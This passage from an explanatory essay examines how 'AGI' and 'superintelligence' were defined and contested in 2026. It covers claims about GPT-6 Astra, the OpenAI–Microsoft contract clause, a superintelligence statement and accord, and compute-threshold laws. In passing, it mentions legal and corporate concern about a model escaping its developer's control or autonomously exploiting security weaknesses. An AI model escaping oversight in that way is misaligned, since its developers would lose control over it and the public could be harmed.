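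Huang's two answers are consistent because the first compares AI with a founder who has one hit product, and the second compares it with a large organisation. Fortune points out that few AI researchers accept Fridman's test, since building a successful company may not require the full range of human mental skills. Agents could also pass the test by luck. If each app had a one-in-a-million chance of reaching $1 billion and agents launched a million of them, the chance of at least one success would be 63 per cent, and that success would be weak evidence of the agents' general ability. Huang and his critics could agree about everything these agents can do and still disagree about whether to call them AGI.

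*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), an essay in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, made a more academic case. Part of its evidence was that language models had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations and that the essay redefines it as success on tests. This simplifies the history, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was largely about whether a system could do work that otherwise needed human intelligence.

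Their other objections are factual. In one experiment, people and models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to withhold judgement while models gave confident answers. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors conclude that similar results can come from different ways of thinking. Overconfidence is also a flaw in the results themselves, so it matters even under definitions that consider only performance. Most of the studies cited are from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models released in late 2026.

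### The Astra briefing

In the spring, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of AGI that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. His standard was AI that could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, even if it was still jagged, and he expected it within a couple of years. On 3 September he told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, "I think we're there," but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Franzen (2026) took the title of a VentureBeat article, *Welcome to the AGI era*, from his closing words. Fortune (2026) adds that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

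It is unclear which definition he was using. Franzen sets the claim beside OpenAI's charter, while Constantin cites the company's other wording, "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Brockman's main evidence was that Astra can operate ordinary software as a person does, so companies no longer have to build a special connection to each program. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had needed about 75 minutes for each task and scored 65.7 per cent. Astra cut the time to about 40 minutes and raised the score to 72.6 per cent. Business Standard also reports that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a collection of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench,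 which tests whole workflows.

These results are good evidence of greater autonomy, but they don't show that Astra can do almost any task on a computer, which was Brockman's standard in the spring. They also don't show that Astra is worse than people, which would require human scores on the same tasks. OpenAI has a more relevant test, GDPval, in which experts compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, but the newsletter Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left it out. Even a high score on GDPval wouldn't show that Astra can work autonomously, because someone else has written the instructions for each task.

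OpenAI also emphasised Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation saying Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" (OpenAI). But the foundation declined to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a small part of that range. It had also said when it released the games that a top score would not prove AGI, so critics can't fairly accuse it of changing the rules after Astra won. That accusation may be harder to answer next time, because the foundation is considering tests of recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which many people couldn't pass.

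The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a mixed verdict on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He writes that the model is a genuine advance, according to multiple reports, and welcomes its use of symbolic models of the games, an approach he had promoted for years. He considers the robustness of that ability the key unknown, and suspects that Astra will do best where answers are easy to check and will have many problems with open-ended work.

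Information Age spoke to two Australian researchers. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to both of OpenAI's definitions. The one in its charter relies on a judgement about which work is valuable, and "smarter than humans" leaves the comparison group open. She doesn't believe Astra is an AGI, because no definition is stable enough to support the claim. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to withhold the label, but it is an equally good reason not to conclude that Astra isn't an AGI.

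### "AGI has arrived"

Huang returned to the subject on 6 September, posting that AGI had arrived with Astra. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he didn't define AGI but did mention the Nvidia hardware used to train the model. Fortune (2026) reports that he put the number of chips at 100,000 after deleting a post that said 300,000. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, since Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't make his claim false.

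Marcus's own standard is much higher. He judged that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he drew up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The criteria come from a bet between them and range from following the plot of a new film to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that several are closer to superintelligence. That criticism is fair if AGI means matching an ordinary person, since few people could meet all the criteria.

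Unusually, the consultancy Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. It defined AGI as software that can pursue goals in different domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester judges that Astra has reached "competent AGI", the first of four stages, because Astra wrote its own software tools during some of the games, learned within a session and can clarify a user's goals.

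Publishing the criteria in advance prevented Forrester from fitting them to the result. But to meet the first stage, a system only has to work within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is a weak form of both generality and autonomy. Forrester also acknowledges that Astra loses what it learns at the end of each run. Under the definition that Hendrycks led and Marcus helped to develop, Astra would lose points for long-term memory, and a system needs full marks to be an AGI.

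More evidence about Astra could settle some of these disputes but not others.

| Dispute | About facts or the word? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is building a briefly valuable company enough? | The word | A choice of definition |
| Does learning count if it disappears after each run? | The word; both sides accept that it disappears | A choice of definition |
| Must an AGI make Nobel-level discoveries? | The word | A choice of comparison group |
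| Can Astra do most office work without supervision? | Facts, once "most" has a meaning | Trials in a random sample of jobs |
| Does skill at the games carry over to open-ended work? | Facts | New tasks with human scores |
| Can an eight-year-old still beat Astra at simple things? | Facts | Finding such tasks |

Sam Altman took a different position from his colleague. On a podcast before the briefing, he called AGI a "very poorly defined" and irrelevant marketing term, but also said it was "sort of" here, or close. He thought declaring that AGI had arrived would have no significance. Walsh replied that the term matters to OpenAI because the company needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money. Information Age, which reports both remarks, notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

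### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

For several years, the term "AGI" had a legal effect. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in exchange for rights to its technology and a share of its revenue. According to OpenAI's published account of its structure, those rights covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI could therefore have withheld its most valuable systems from Microsoft, its largest investor, by declaring that it had reached AGI.

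In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a narrower test. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, which could expect a large return before losing access to OpenAI's technology. The test was also easier to apply than the charter's definition, although forecasts of future profit are open to dispute. But it was a poor measure of intelligence, since a brilliant system might earn nothing if a competitor gave away a similar one.

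The companies replaced these arrangements in October 2025. Under the terms announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include systems built after AGI. The panel's decision would still matter in three ways:

- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, although it could spread the payments already due over a longer period.
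- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.
- Microsoft's cloud service would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers.

Press reports put the revenue share at about 20 per cent. At that rate, a company with annual revenue of $40 billion would save $8 billion a year by convincing the panel that it had achieved AGI. Because of the panel, OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but the announcement did not name the members or say which definition they would use. They would have had to choose between the charter's definition and competing ones with billions of dollars at stake. The agreement set a clearer measure for Microsoft, whose models would be subject to limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before a declaration.

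On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's revenue payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Tech Trenches. When reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The newsletter writer M.G. Siegler calls it insane that a key contractual term ever depended on a word the two companies couldn't define.

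Brockman's welcome to the AGI era came 129 days after the change. A sceptic might say that OpenAI used the term "AGI" freely once it could no longer start a dispute with Microsoft. The change also removed one financial reason to make the claim, since reaching AGI no longer spares OpenAI any revenue payments, although the company still has an interest in attracting investors.

### Superintelligence in a petition and at the White House

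In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

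"All humans" could mean each person individually or humanity working together, and a ban based on the second meaning would permit far more powerful systems. Either version would be hard to enforce as written because it prohibits development, so officials would have to intervene before the system existed, when nobody could test its abilities. The description conveys what the signatories fear, but a law would also need to specify signs that inspectors could observe before a system was built.

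In September 2026, the United States government began using the term "superintelligence", written as two words. After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and has no legal force. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

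The administration does not appear to have published a definition of the term by 7 October. If the term means what it did in the 2025 statement, the accord concerns systems that probably don't exist yet, but if it means any very advanced AI, the accord covers products that the companies already sell. The difference matters little legally while the accord is voluntary, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty that let one country inspect the other's laboratories.

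### Laws that use neither word

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) avoid this problem by starting with the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later modifications |
| Adjustment | The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, and a developer can contest its model's status | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
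| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents |

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

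A developer can make this calculation before training begins, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's view of intelligence. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after a little over two years developers could use a tenth of the computation to match a model that just reached California's threshold. A small model designed for biology could be dangerous while staying below both thresholds. The count also omits changes made after training, such as a better harness, which greatly improved Astra's results without changing its parameters.

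Legislators can instead name the abilities or harms that worry them. SB 53 does this in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such incidents include a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. This definition is much closer to what the law is meant to prevent, and it can cover a system that isn't generally intelligent. But someone has to test for each ability, the tests may miss some of what a model can do, and a list can omit a danger nobody has thought of.

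Governments have limited power to run such tests before release, which leaves much to the developer's judgement. Constantin explains that the American review of Astra was voluntary and explicitly did not count as advance approval, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

A trigger based on AGI or superintelligence could cover dangers missing from any list, and would not go out of date as training became cheaper. But the parties to the OpenAI–Microsoft contract had to decide who would judge whether AGI had arrived, and each had a financial interest in the answer. The two laws reduce this problem by using computing power to determine which developers must assess their models, and by specifying the harms they must look for.

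OpenAI based its precautions for Astra on the model's potential capabilities, so it did not have to decide whether Astra was an AGI. Its internal safety rules have a "critical" level for models that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company slowed the release to add safety tests after deciding that Astra could reach this level, and limited the most powerful cybersecurity features to a small group of trusted testers.
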